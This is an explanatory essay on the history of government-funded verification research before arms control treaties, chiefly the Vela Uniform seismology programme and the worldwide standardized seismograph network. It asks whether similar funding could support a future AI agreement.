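# How governments funded verification research before arms control treaties, and whether the same could work for AI

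## What verification research is and what it is supposed to achieve

Verification research is scientific work on how one government could check that another is keeping an arms control agreement. It produces instruments, data, methods of analysis and people who know how to use them. Governments have several times paid for it before any agreement existed. They funded seismology before a nuclear test ban, chemistry before a ban on chemical weapons, and physics for agreements on dismantling warheads that have not yet been concluded. Whether public money could do the same for a future agreement on artificial intelligence depends on how much the research contributed to the results in those cases.

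In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, but nobody could say with confidence whether an underground explosion could be distinguished from an earthquake. The only fully contained underground test until then was RAINIER, a small explosion that the United States set off in Nevada in September 1957. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, only a few tens of institutions practised seismology, mostly using paper records that outsiders rarely saw. According to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account of expert talks in Geneva that summer, the worldwide network that the experts designed would detect a one-kiloton underground explosion but could distinguish only a small percentage of such explosions from earthquakes. A government could therefore always claim that a suspicious tremor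 was natural.

### Monitoring and verification

People often use "verification" for two different jobs. *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft's essay on who should judge compliance, separates them. Monitoring is gathering data that bear on an obligation, for example with a seismometer that records ground motion from a foreign test site. Verification is a judgement, made at the political level, on whether a party is complying. The US State Department delivers such judgements in an annual report to Congress, and sometimes charges a violation. Inspectors only monitor. They may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because they have seen one place at one time and a judgement may need everything else a government knows.

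*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a report for the US Congress, divides the process more finely, into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution (what a country does once it concludes that another has broken the rules). Research can improve the monitoring and analysis, and it can show treaty drafters which limits are measurable. Woolf describes evaluation as essentially political, because some uncertainty always remains after the analysis and leaders must decide whether it matters. Better seismology may reduce what is in dispute, but leaders will still have to make that decision.

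National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it operates from outside the other country and would operate anyway for intelligence. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water relied on these alone. An on-site inspection puts people inside the other country. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases and the places where each side destroyed its weapons. Scoville expected inspectors looking for a secret underground test to search for recently used mine shafts, tunnels and abandoned instruments and, if suspicion was very high, to drill many hundreds of feet for a sample of radioactive material.

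UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says verification aims to detect violations, deter them and build confidence among the parties. Woolf writes that the United States has deemed a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it is confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, even if it might miss smaller ones. This standard gives researchers limited guidance, because somebody still has to decide how large a secret test is militarily significant, which is not a scientific question. Monitoring also cannot prove that a state is complying, since inspectors may have missed the right site or come at the wrong time. Ifft therefore advises international bodies to be careful about certifying compliance.

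### The seismology a test ban needs

An earthquake or an explosion sends out several kinds of wave. Body waves travel through the Earth's deep interior. The fastest of them, the P-wave, moves through rock much as sound moves through air and reaches a distant station first. The slower S-wave shakes the rock at right angles to its path. Surface waves spread over the ground and oscillate far more slowly. They complete about one cycle every 20 seconds, while body waves at a distant station typically range from one cycle every two seconds to five cycles per second.

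Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means waves ten times larger. They can measure it from body waves (mb) or from surface waves (Ms). The energy of a nuclear explosion, its yield, comes in kilotons, one kiloton being the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. Converting magnitude into yield is harder than it sounds, because the rock matters. Richards and Zavales give two relations from later research, with Y for the yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10:

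- Nevada Test Site: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were both prepared to consider a ban on underground nuclear tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. American experts thought this corresponded to a yield of about 20 kilotons. Later estimates of how magnitude relates to yield put it at roughly 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the same limit would have restricted Soviet tests much more than American ones.

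Detection means picking a signal out of the background noise and matching the records of different stations to one event. After the RAINIER test, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the test's signals had reached only 250 miles (about 400 kilometres). Scientists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres based on a record from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales note that the Alaskan record showed many blips similar to the one attributed to RAINIER in the same 24 hours.

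Location means working out where the event happened from the times its seismic waves reached several stations. In December 1961 the United States fired a three-kiloton device, GNOME, about 350 metres down in a salt dome in New Mexico. The seismic estimate of its depth was about 130 kilometres, so deep that the explosion would have been classified as an earthquake.

The real obstacle was discrimination, or telling an explosion from an earthquake. The experts of 1958 relied mainly on the first motion of the P-wave. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some of them. In practice, noise often hid the first motion. The method that eventually worked compares an event's surface-wave magnitude with its body-wave magnitude, because underground explosions produce surface waves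 inefficiently. In data from Nevada, earthquakes had surface waves on average more than six times larger than those of explosions with the same body-wave magnitude.

A state might also cheat by decoupling, which means firing the device in an underground cavity so large that the surrounding rock springs back instead of deforming permanently. This weakens the signal. In 1959, the physicist Albert Latter calculated that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, while a US government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely.

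A recent dispute involves nearly all of these terms. On 22 June 2020 the International Monitoring System, the global sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart in western China. In February 2026 US officials accused China of having carried out a nuclear test that day. They put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, and ThePrint reported that one of them alleged decoupling. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, replied that it can identify explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT and above, but that these events were far smaller and it could not determine their cause from this data alone. The head of seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring institute, told NPR in a story carried by Connecticut Public (2026) that the ratios of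 the waves were consistent with an explosion, but that a weak signal at a single station was not strong evidence. Satellite pictures did not settle the dispute either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

So detection succeeded and discrimination did not, but one government reached a verdict anyway. It may have unpublished evidence, but outsiders cannot tell, which is a standing weakness of verification by national means. Research can at least narrow the technical gap. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

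### Four agreements

The descriptions of the test bans below follow the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The descriptions of the chemical weapons treaty follow *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Agreement | Date | What it bans | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Signed August 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Yes, since October 1963 |
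| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (United States and Soviet Union) | Signed 1974 | Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Yes, since 1990 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Opened for signature January 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons; parties must destroy existing stocks | Yes, since April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | Opened for signature September 1996 | All nuclear explosions | No |

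The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not, according to a declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Arms control treaties vary widely in how much checking they provide for. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has no verification provisions, while any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" on another party's territory, and that party may not refuse.

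### The argument for paying early

The case for funding verification research before a treaty has four steps. Funding brings people and data into the field. They produce a monitoring capability. Other governments come to believe that the capability works, and this makes agreement more likely. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

The easiest part to check is whether money brings in researchers, instruments and records that would not otherwise have existed. The nuclear record is encouraging. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Vela Uniform, the Defense Department's programme on detecting underground explosions, began in 1959. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts cumulative federal spending on test-detection seismology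 at $202 million by 1970. *Vela*, a page by DARPA, which ran the programme, also credits it with workshops, research grants abroad and community-building, though a sponsor's praise of its own work should carry less weight. Evidence that the money merely paid people already in the field, or that good researchers stayed away, would count against this step. In the 1990s, many leading seismologists chose not to take part in an Air Force grant programme that had budget trouble every year.

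A verification capability has to be demonstrated through measured performance. For a seismic network, this means the smallest explosion it can identify when tested against explosions of known location and yield. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963. The greatest improvements came from observing real underground tests after 1963, of which there were more than 1,500 in three decades, rather than from the work done around the early negotiations. If another field also needs a steady supply of the events it is supposed to detect, money spent before such events exist will probably achieve less.

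The best evidence that verification research is believed comes from foreign scientists and governments with a reason to doubt it. According to the publisher's description of SIPRI's *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969), seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, published a joint assessment of seismic monitoring that year, and delegates of many nations praised a summary of it at the United Nations. Praise is weak evidence, however. It would be more telling if a sceptical government changed its negotiating position because of the science, and a bad sign if a government had the data and still refused to accept it. Legislators and voters also need to be convinced. Allan Krass argued in a 1985 book for SIPRI that most people will never be able to assess monitoring technologies themselves, even with full information, so they must trust someone who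 can.

The link from belief to agreement looks the weakest, and it is also the hardest to test because governments sign treaties for many reasons at once. The general perception in 1963 that seismology could not police underground tests did much to keep those tests out of that year's treaty. Doubt about verification can therefore obstruct an agreement, but it doesn't follow that confidence would have produced one. Governments also agreed to the 1972 convention banning biological weapons without any verification measures. According to SIPRI, several countries expected that treaty to be easier to reach because the weapons were widely believed to have limited military use. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) finds that even under treaties with elaborate verification, success in resolving disputes depends primarily on the parties' commitment to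 arms control.

### Techniques, people and confidence

A programme may create a technique that works, a community trained to use and criticise it, or public confidence in the results. These are separate achievements, and the test ban provides examples of each being absent.

Scientists had described using surface waves to identify earthquakes by January 1959. In the US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, a panel of scientists advising the White House conservatively estimated that these waves could identify a quarter of events equivalent to five kilotons or more as earthquakes. The panel had to rely on instruments not designed for the purpose, and it complained that seismic research had lacked support. The technique was promising, but the field lacked the people and equipment to develop it. For the next four years, participants in the test ban debate still considered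 little except the P-wave as a means of identification.

Experts can also be too confident in a verification technique. In 1958, the Geneva experts agreed that their network, which relied on the first motion of seismic waves, would identify at least 90 percent of five-kiloton disturbances. Scoville thought the system, combined with inspections, would be adequate to deter any nation from a secret test above one kiloton. First motion later proved very unreliable.

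Later the positions reversed. *The Detection of Underground Explosions* (Bullard, 1966), an article in *Scientific American*, reported that new methods could identify the great majority of earthquakes and explosions, and declared that the technical basis for extending the test ban was established. The comprehensive treaty opened for signature 30 years later. Even the much looser Threshold treaty, with its 150-kiloton limit, was still stuck in the US Senate under President Reagan, amid arguments over Soviet cheating described in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* By then the United States had been paying seismologists to study Soviet explosions for more than 20 years.

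## Choosing what to fund before a treaty exists

Government funding for verification research began in earnest with Vela Uniform in the autumn of 1959. Bates (1962), in *Detection and Identification of Nuclear Explosions Underground (Project VELA UNIFORM)*, described it as the first full national effort to develop a specific arms control technology, so its designers had no earlier programme to copy. They started with a plan for a monitoring network that scientists from both blocs had agreed on in 1958, and new test data suggesting that the network would not work as promised.

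### The 1958 Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that a ban was a political question experts could not settle, but he gave way in May 1958. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reports that scientists from eight countries held 30 sessions there and found underground explosions the hardest to detect. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a paper for the National Security Council, reports that the existing American system could detect nearly all underground explosions of ten kilotons or more but could not identify them as nuclear.

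The size of the network depended on how small a test it had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that it would take a network of about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of one-kiloton events from the first motion of the P-wave at five stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. The conference recommended this network, with the five-kiloton standard described earlier. A tenth of the events of that size would still need an inspection. Richards and Zavales report that the Soviets estimated 20 such events a year and the Americans 100. The experts did not settle who could order an inspection.

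The Geneva experts had based everything they said about underground nuclear explosions on the 1.7-kiloton RAINIER test. In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. Only two of them, LOGAN at 5 kilotons and BLANCA at 19, gave seismic data good enough to check the Geneva estimates. The explosions appeared to produce weaker signals than the experts had assumed. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so even slightly weaker signals meant that many more earthquakes could be mistaken for an explosion of a given yield. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network would reach 90 percent identification only at about 20 kilotons.

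Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number in those two countries was about zero. The government was choosing what to fund using estimates that went from far too optimistic to far too pessimistic within six months.

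Soviet and American experts argued over the new data in Geneva at the end of 1959. Barth describes how each side fitted its own line to the same few explosions, with M for seismic magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The American and Soviet lines almost meet at 20 kilotons, with magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07, but are more than half a magnitude apart at one kiloton. The American line implied 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide above the magnitude of a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet experts put the number at 7,400 and later at 3,000. The two sides disagreed partly about whether to count stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Hans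 Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, defended the theory of decoupling alongside Albert Latter, who opposed one. More explosions would have left less room for disagreement, but the episode also suggests that a government may need more than good data to believe the other side's scientists.

### The Berkner Panel

At the State Department's suggestion, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement on 28 December 1958, with Lloyd Berkner as chair. This panel made the early estimate for surface waves. Its first task was to find ways to improve the Geneva network without adding manned posts. According to its report, published by the State Department, the panel met for two days in January, considered 13 techniques and picked out four as promising.

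The panel proposed four improvements to seismic monitoring. One was to use surface waves. Another was to put 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, which would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. A third was to lower a seismometer several thousand feet down a hole, where early trials suggested a tenfold gain was possible. The fourth was to place unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, about 35 for every manned post. The apparatus for each station might cost $10,000 to $30,000, not including a road or helicopter pad to reach it.

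Three of these four ideas would mainly have given a cleaner record of the P-wave, and so of its first motion, which later proved unreliable. Surface waves were the only new clue among the four, and the panel was cautious about them. A funder who chose only the most confident recommendations would have spent most of the money on measuring first motion more accurately.

The panel recommended research as well as repairs to the network. It complained that seismology lacked support and said vigorous research was certain to bring improvements nobody could yet predict. A fuller report, *The Need for Fundamental Research in Seismology*, followed. The New York Times printed the text on 13 June 1959, according to the references in *Maurice Ewing, Frank Press, and the long-period seismographs at Lamont and Caltech* (2014). The panel wanted modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations. It outlined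 a budget of about $18 million a year for seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years for chemical and nuclear explosions to study.

Several panel members worked in the field they wanted to enlarge. One of them, Frank Press, was at the California Institute of Technology, where the programme's contracts later supported his graduate students. This was a conflict of interest, but so few institutions practised seismology that it is difficult to see whom else Killian could have asked.

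### Who should run it

On 23 April 1959, Killian met the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the deputy secretary of defense to decide who would carry out the panel's advice. They gave the job to the Defense Department, with support from the commission and NASA. The commission, which built and tested the country's nuclear weapons, was never a serious candidate to lead. According to a 1975 history written for ARPA by Richard J. Barber Associates, Lewis Strauss and others at the commission bitterly opposed any restriction on testing.

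On 2 September 1959 the secretary of defense gave responsibility for the research programme to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which the department had created the year before, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. ARPA had about 70 professional staff for all its work, from missile defence to rocket fuel. The natural choice within the department had been the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which already monitored foreign nuclear tests and expected to manage the programme. It had the best seismologists in government and the secret data, and it had largely drafted the research plan.

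A few weeks later the agency signed ARPA Order 102, which passed money to the Air Force for research on monitoring nuclear tests. The Air Force office did much of the technical work under an agency that knew less about it. Jack Ruina, ARPA's director from 1961 to 1963, admitted, "Nobody in our place knew as much." According to the ARPA history, the department accepted this because it wanted the programme to be publicly visible during the test ban talks. The Air Force office felt almost betrayed. It also held classified data that ARPA's managers needed to set priorities and avoid paying for the same work twice. Access to these data remained a serious problem throughout Ruina's time as director.

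ARPA tried to make up for its weakness by recruiting an eminent scientist to head its nuclear test detection office. One of its officials suggested one of the Latter brothers, who both worked at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. ARPA opened the office in May 1960 but failed to attract a scientist of that standing that year.

### The money and the portfolio

The figures usually quoted for this period measure different things. The $0.7 million a year before 1960 probably leaves out much of what the armed forces already spent on detection. The Defense Department had paid for new seismographs at Columbia University's Lamont observatory in the early 1950s, and Romney had worked on detecting Soviet tests for an Air Force contractor since 1949, according to AIP's *Oral history interview with Carl Romney* (1998). The $18 million is what the panel proposed spending on research and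 instruments, excluding the cost of the explosions.

Actual spending on Vela Uniform was about $10 million in the fiscal year to June 1960. It then rose to a rate of about $66 million a year, and Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, called the programme the largest "terrestrial science effort" in the United States. His $66 million figure covers the whole programme, including instruments for other countries, prototype stations and underground explosions. The National Research Council's figure of $202 million for seismology includes the cost of building and running large arrays and the worldwide station network, and is not adjusted for inflation.

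Spread over ten years, $202 million is about $20 million a year, close to what the Berkner Panel had asked for and far below $66 million. Much of the difference may come from nuclear explosions that the programme had planned for research. The government postponed them indefinitely in 1960 because it could not agree with the Soviet Union on safeguards against using them to develop weapons.

ARPA's first assignment listed seven tasks. Six appear below with the organisations most involved, as far as the ARPA history, Richards and Zavales, Bates and later interviews identify them. The seventh was to answer technical questions from the negotiators in Geneva as they arose.

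| Task | Work | Main organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Earthquakes, explosions and the structure of the Earth | Universities and companies, largely under Air Force contracts |
| Standard stations | A worldwide network of identical instruments (the WWSSN) | US Coast and Geodetic Survey |
| Prototype stations and arrays | Trials of the Geneva design and possible improvements | ARPA and the Air Force monitoring office, with industrial contractors |
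| Dedicated explosions | Chemical and nuclear tests in different kinds of rock | ARPA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Atomic Support Agency |
| Data centre | Collecting, analysing and distributing results | United Electrodynamics, later part of Teledyne |
| Inspection methods | Techniques for inspectors at a suspected test site | ARPA |

Two sister programmes aimed to detect explosions high above the Earth, Vela Sierra from the ground and Vela Hotel from satellites. ARPA also invited proposals from anyone with a useful idea, including foreign organisations and companies. By April 1960 one of its staff had surveyed European seismologists and found wide interest in taking part.

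### What the money did to seismology

Barth estimates that the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology more than 30-fold in the early 1960s. He concludes that this turned a small academic discipline into a large undertaking shared by universities, industry and the military.

The effect on individual careers is clearest in *Charles Archambeau* (1998), Barth's notes from an interview for the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Archambeau came from a poor mining family, studied physics and entered Caltech in 1959 in one of its largest geophysics classes. He recalled that most of his fellow students could not have afforded to study there without defence contracts, which paid them as research associates. He added that oil companies were not paying to educate scientists, so Vela had little competition for them. Archambeau spent two years at the programme's data centre and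 then returned to Caltech with tenure. Others moved from universities into government, including John DeNoyer, who left a teaching post at the University of Michigan for a defence institute and then became a Vela manager at ARPA, according to AIP's *Oral history interview with John M. DeNoyer* (1998).

The research agenda also widened. Before Vela, seismologists had hardly studied how earthquakes and explosions generate waves, apart from the first motion. Archambeau thought that scientists' own interests drove the change more than instructions from Washington did. Calls for proposals covered almost everything in the field, and applicants described their existing interests in terms that fit the calls. *Vela Uniform as of Early 1963* (Bates and Pakiser, 1963) lists among the early results better knowledge of the Earth's crust and upper mantle and of background noise, which is useful to any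 seismologist.

This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, that money brings people and data, although much of it comes from what one beneficiary, Archambeau, remembered more than 30 years later. He was critical of the funding, however, and thought that much of the money was wasted and that most of it went on equipment. The scientists who reviewed proposals were largely the same people who submitted them, and he could not remember a Caltech proposal being refused outright. Peer review cannot be very selective when a field is this small and its budget grows this fast.

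### Was the programme meant to bring a ban closer?

Some of the people involved in Vela Uniform wanted a test ban and others wanted to prevent one, and historians can find support for at least three accounts of the program's purpose.

White House evidence suggests that Eisenhower wanted to make a ban possible. In April 1960 his new science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told officials that the president wanted the programme to improve detection, not merely establish its limits. The State Department added that Eisenhower fully supported letting the Soviets see the results. Herbert York, who directed research at the Defense Department, later boasted that he and Kistiakowsky had personally kept the voluntary halt in testing going in 1959 and 1960 by rebutting claims that the Russians were secretly testing. In the talk *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of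 Nuclear Test Ban*, Jih (2024), a US government official, credits Vela and the defence research that followed with providing the technical basis for all American test ban negotiations.

A research programme can also give a government a good reason to wait. According to the abstract of *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1961), the United States would join a treaty only if an effective control system policed it. The research would need two to three years to improve detection markedly. Under that policy, every new difficulty the scientists discovered was an argument for delay. When the Americans presented decoupling in Geneva, the Soviets asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. The Defense Department also had plans to attach weapons-effects experiments to the proposed nuclear explosions.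 Archambeau thought that some people in the programme did not care whether anyone solved the detection problem, though he did not believe there was an organised plot. Lynn Sykes, a Lamont seismologist, made a stronger charge about a later period, around the 1980s. He said in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that very conservative people at DARPA had tried to suppress the subject.

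Vela's findings weakened the case against a ban, so the programme was a poor way to delay one, if delay was the aim. In early 1963, participants in Vela testified to Congress that the Soviet Union had only a third to a half as many earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given yield as the government had expected. They also reported that distant stations could detect events of magnitude 4.0 and perhaps smaller, according to a March 1963 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

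The third account is that Vela Uniform was an intelligence programme. The National Research Council describes the programme's purpose as improving the nation's ability to detect, identify and characterise foreign nuclear explosions, which the United States would have wanted with or without a treaty. The Air Force office that wrote the plan existed to monitor foreign tests. The office's dispute with ARPA ended only when a comprehensive test ban was no longer a political priority and ARPA shifted towards helping the Defense Department monitor tests without one.

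The choice of ARPA is the best guide to what the founders intended. If they had wanted only intelligence, they could have left the work with the Air Force office, which was more expert and already had the secret data. They accepted a less competent manager so that they could show the programme to the public and the Soviet Union. Most likely, the White House commissioned Vela Uniform to make a test ban possible, and the Air Force carried out much of it for intelligence. Whatever the programme's purpose, opponents of a ban could use its more discouraging findings.

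### What a wrong choice would have looked like

The main scientific choice was whether to improve the agreed network or to study seismology broadly. Improving the network alone would have let stations detect ever smaller events without being able to identify them. The array at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, the first of several that the programme built to the Geneva design, had a similar problem. It appeared able to detect a one-kiloton explosion more than 2,000 miles away, but it could not reliably identify an explosion until the yield approached five kilotons. Vela was also paying for research on other kinds of wave, so it did not depend on the Geneva design to solve this problem.

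Choosing between large instruments and people was harder. The Large Aperture Seismic Array, which began operating in 1965, used the same principle as underwater listening systems. Archambeau recalled that academic seismologists doubted it from the start, because the Earth's crust is much less uniform than the ocean and would scramble signals across so wide an array. Array processing became a powerful tool, but he thought the government could have developed it for much less money. If smaller arrays on better sites performed as well, a comparison would have shown funders the mistake, but someone has to plan and pay for that comparison in advance.

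At the same time, ARPA was trying another way of building a field in materials research. It gave three universities four-year contracts, added another year of funding annually, and promised to repay the cost of new laboratory space over ten years. Such guarantees suit research that will take a long time to produce results, but they also make it difficult to stop funding a department that has produced little.

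Confident experts can also reject a good idea. York and ARPA's director, Austin Betts, were sceptical of detecting nuclear tests from satellites. They thought it would be exceptionally expensive and that nobody expected the Russians to test in outer space. A working group proposed a four-year, $100 million plan in March 1960, but the government approved only a limited programme that November. Satellite detection turned out to be fairly simple and cheap, and became one of ARPA's best-known successes. The limited programme had allowed work to continue at little cost until there was evidence that York and Betts were wrong.

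The deadline was the choice most likely to go wrong. Bates promised a marked improvement within two years. Robert Sproull, who became ARPA's director in 1963, said in a DARPA interview that Vela Uniform was irrelevant at the time of that year's treaty, which still allowed underground tests, and became very important only later. In the summer of 1963, anyone judging the programme by its own timetable would have had good reason to close it. Seismologists reached the capability that the United States had wanted several years later.

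## Building shared instruments and open data

By the summer of 1963, Vela Uniform had done little for the treaty negotiators, but it had installed dozens of new seismographs around the world. They belonged to the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN), one of the cheaper parts of the programme. Within a few years, seismologists were using the network's records to answer questions unrelated to nuclear weapons.

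### Why records from different stations did not match

A seismograph magnifies some periods of vibration more than others, so seismologists have to correct its record to learn how the ground moved. *Historical seismograms* (Okal 2015) describes two of the most successful early designs. Wiechert's mechanical seismograph, used at 96 stations, typically magnified fast vibrations 100 to 200 times. Golitsyn's electromagnetic seismograph, used at 32 stations, reached about 2,000 times, but only over a narrow band of periods. The same earthquake therefore left different traces on the two instruments. A seismologist who misjudged the magnification by a factor of ten would get the earthquake's magnitude wrong by one unit.

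At the end of the Second World War, most seismic observatories still lacked properly calibrated instruments, according to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*, and accurate timing became practical only when crystal clocks went on sale after the war. Staff at many observatories did not know how much their instruments magnified ground motion. A P-wave travels roughly eight kilometres in a second just below the Earth's crust, so a clock error of a few seconds could shift an earthquake's calculated location by tens of kilometres. Outsiders usually had to rely on bulletins of readings made by station staff.

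The idea of using identical instruments predated Vela. Tripathy-Lang and Bohon's *Global seismographic networks part I* describes a network of about 30 nearly identical seismographs that John Milne set up around 1900. Columbia University's Lamont observatory placed about a dozen long-period seismographs around the world for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, an international programme of observations. Vela's planners drew on Lamont's experience, but worked on a much larger scale and added uniform calibration and a central copying service.

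### The standard station

The US Coast and Geodetic Survey ran the project with advice from a committee of scientists. The committee wanted reliable instruments of a proven type that needed no extensive development, according to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*. Each station had six seismometers, three for short-period waves and three for long-period waves. In each set, one seismometer recorded vertical motion and two recorded horizontal motion at right angles to each other. Using two separate sets suppressed the noise from ocean waves, which keep the ground trembling at periods of about three to nine seconds.

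Operators could double the short-period magnification in steps from 3,125 to 400,000. Changing it did not significantly alter which periods the instrument was most sensitive to, so a quiet desert station and a noisy island one still produced comparable records. At the beginning and end of every record, the equipment sent a calibration pulse of known strength through the system, which seismologists anywhere could use to work out how the instrument had responded that day. A crystal clock accurate to one part in ten million, or about a hundredth of a second a day, controlled the timing, and a radio time signal checked it every 12 hours.

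### From the Pacific floor to a researcher's desk

On 7 March 1963 an earthquake occurred on the Easter fracture zone in the south-east Pacific. Minutes later its P-wave reached the standard station at Arequipa in Peru, roughly 4,500 kilometres away. The frame of each seismometer moved with the ground while a suspended weight lagged behind, so a coil and a magnet moved relative to each other and produced a small current. The current deflected a galvanometer, which moved a spot of light across photographic paper on a turning drum.

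The station staff developed the paper and sent it to the data centre, then in Washington. The centre photographed it and supplied film copies to anyone who asked, for a nominal charge. Each piece of 70-millimetre film, known as a chip, held one day's record from one instrument. An example in the USGS's *Preserving Historic Records*, from Kevo in Finland, shows the 1971 San Fernando earthquake in California, with an identifying stamp in the corner and calibration pulses at either end of the day. *The Albuquerque Seismological Lab WWSSN Film Chip Preservation Project* (Alejandro, Hutt and colleagues, 2019) puts the total for 1962 to 1978 at about 3.7 million chips.

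Lynn Sykes, then a young seismologist at Lamont, compared the Arequipa records of the Easter earthquake. He could not tell from the short-period record whether the ground had first moved up or down, but the long-period record clearly showed that it had moved up. That gave him one reading, and he needed dozens from stations in every direction.

### Where the stations were and what they cost

Counts of the network's stations range from about 115 to 123, depending on the year. The US Geological Survey's article *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971) gives 115 stations in 61 countries and territories, including one in an Italian castle and another in an Icelandic police station. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the United States presented the network to host countries as basic seismology, without disclosing its full purpose.

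The network had no stations in the Soviet Union, China or Eastern Europe, and few in Africa. Canada and the Soviet Union built their own systems. The gap in coverage was serious for a test ban because the United States had no standard instruments in the countries it most wanted to watch.

By 1967 Vela Uniform had spent about $9 million on equipment, installation and maintenance for the network, according to the National Academies. American institutions had added more than $2.7 million and foreign scientific organisations perhaps more than $6.5 million. Vela's share comes to about $73,000 per station and less than 5 percent of federal spending on test-detection seismology up to 1970. The network cost less than $1 million a year to operate.

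The number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located rose three- to fivefold during the 1960s, and the locations became more precise by a similar factor. The network was not the only cause, because seismologists were also starting to calculate locations by computer. The record was still incomplete. Dahlman (1971) pointed out that any map of earthquakes partly reflects where the stations are, and cited about 250 events from 1970 that Scandinavian and Canadian stations had located but the American agency NOAA had not reported.

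### Sykes's test of the transform fault

In the early 1960s, geologists disagreed about whether continents move. Harry Hess and Robert Dietz had proposed that new sea floor forms along ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads away on both sides. Long cracks called fracture zones cut across these ridges, and the ridge on one side of a crack often lies hundreds of kilometres from its continuation on the other.

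In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson suggested that the offset pieces of a ridge had never been joined and that each was producing its own sea floor. He called the fault between them a transform fault. The obvious explanation had been that a fault tore a continuous ridge apart. The two explanations predict opposite movements. Suppose a ridge runs north to south, and its northern piece lies east of its southern piece. If a fault tore the ridge apart, the rock north of the fault moves east relative to the rock south of it. If Wilson was right, then between the two crests the rock north of the fault moves west, away from the northern crest, and the rock south of it moves east, away from the southern crest.

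Earthquakes can show which way the rock moves. When a fault slips sideways, the upward and downward first motions of the P-wave fall into four alternating quadrants around the earthquake, separated by two planes at right angles. One of these planes is the fault, but first motions alone cannot show which.

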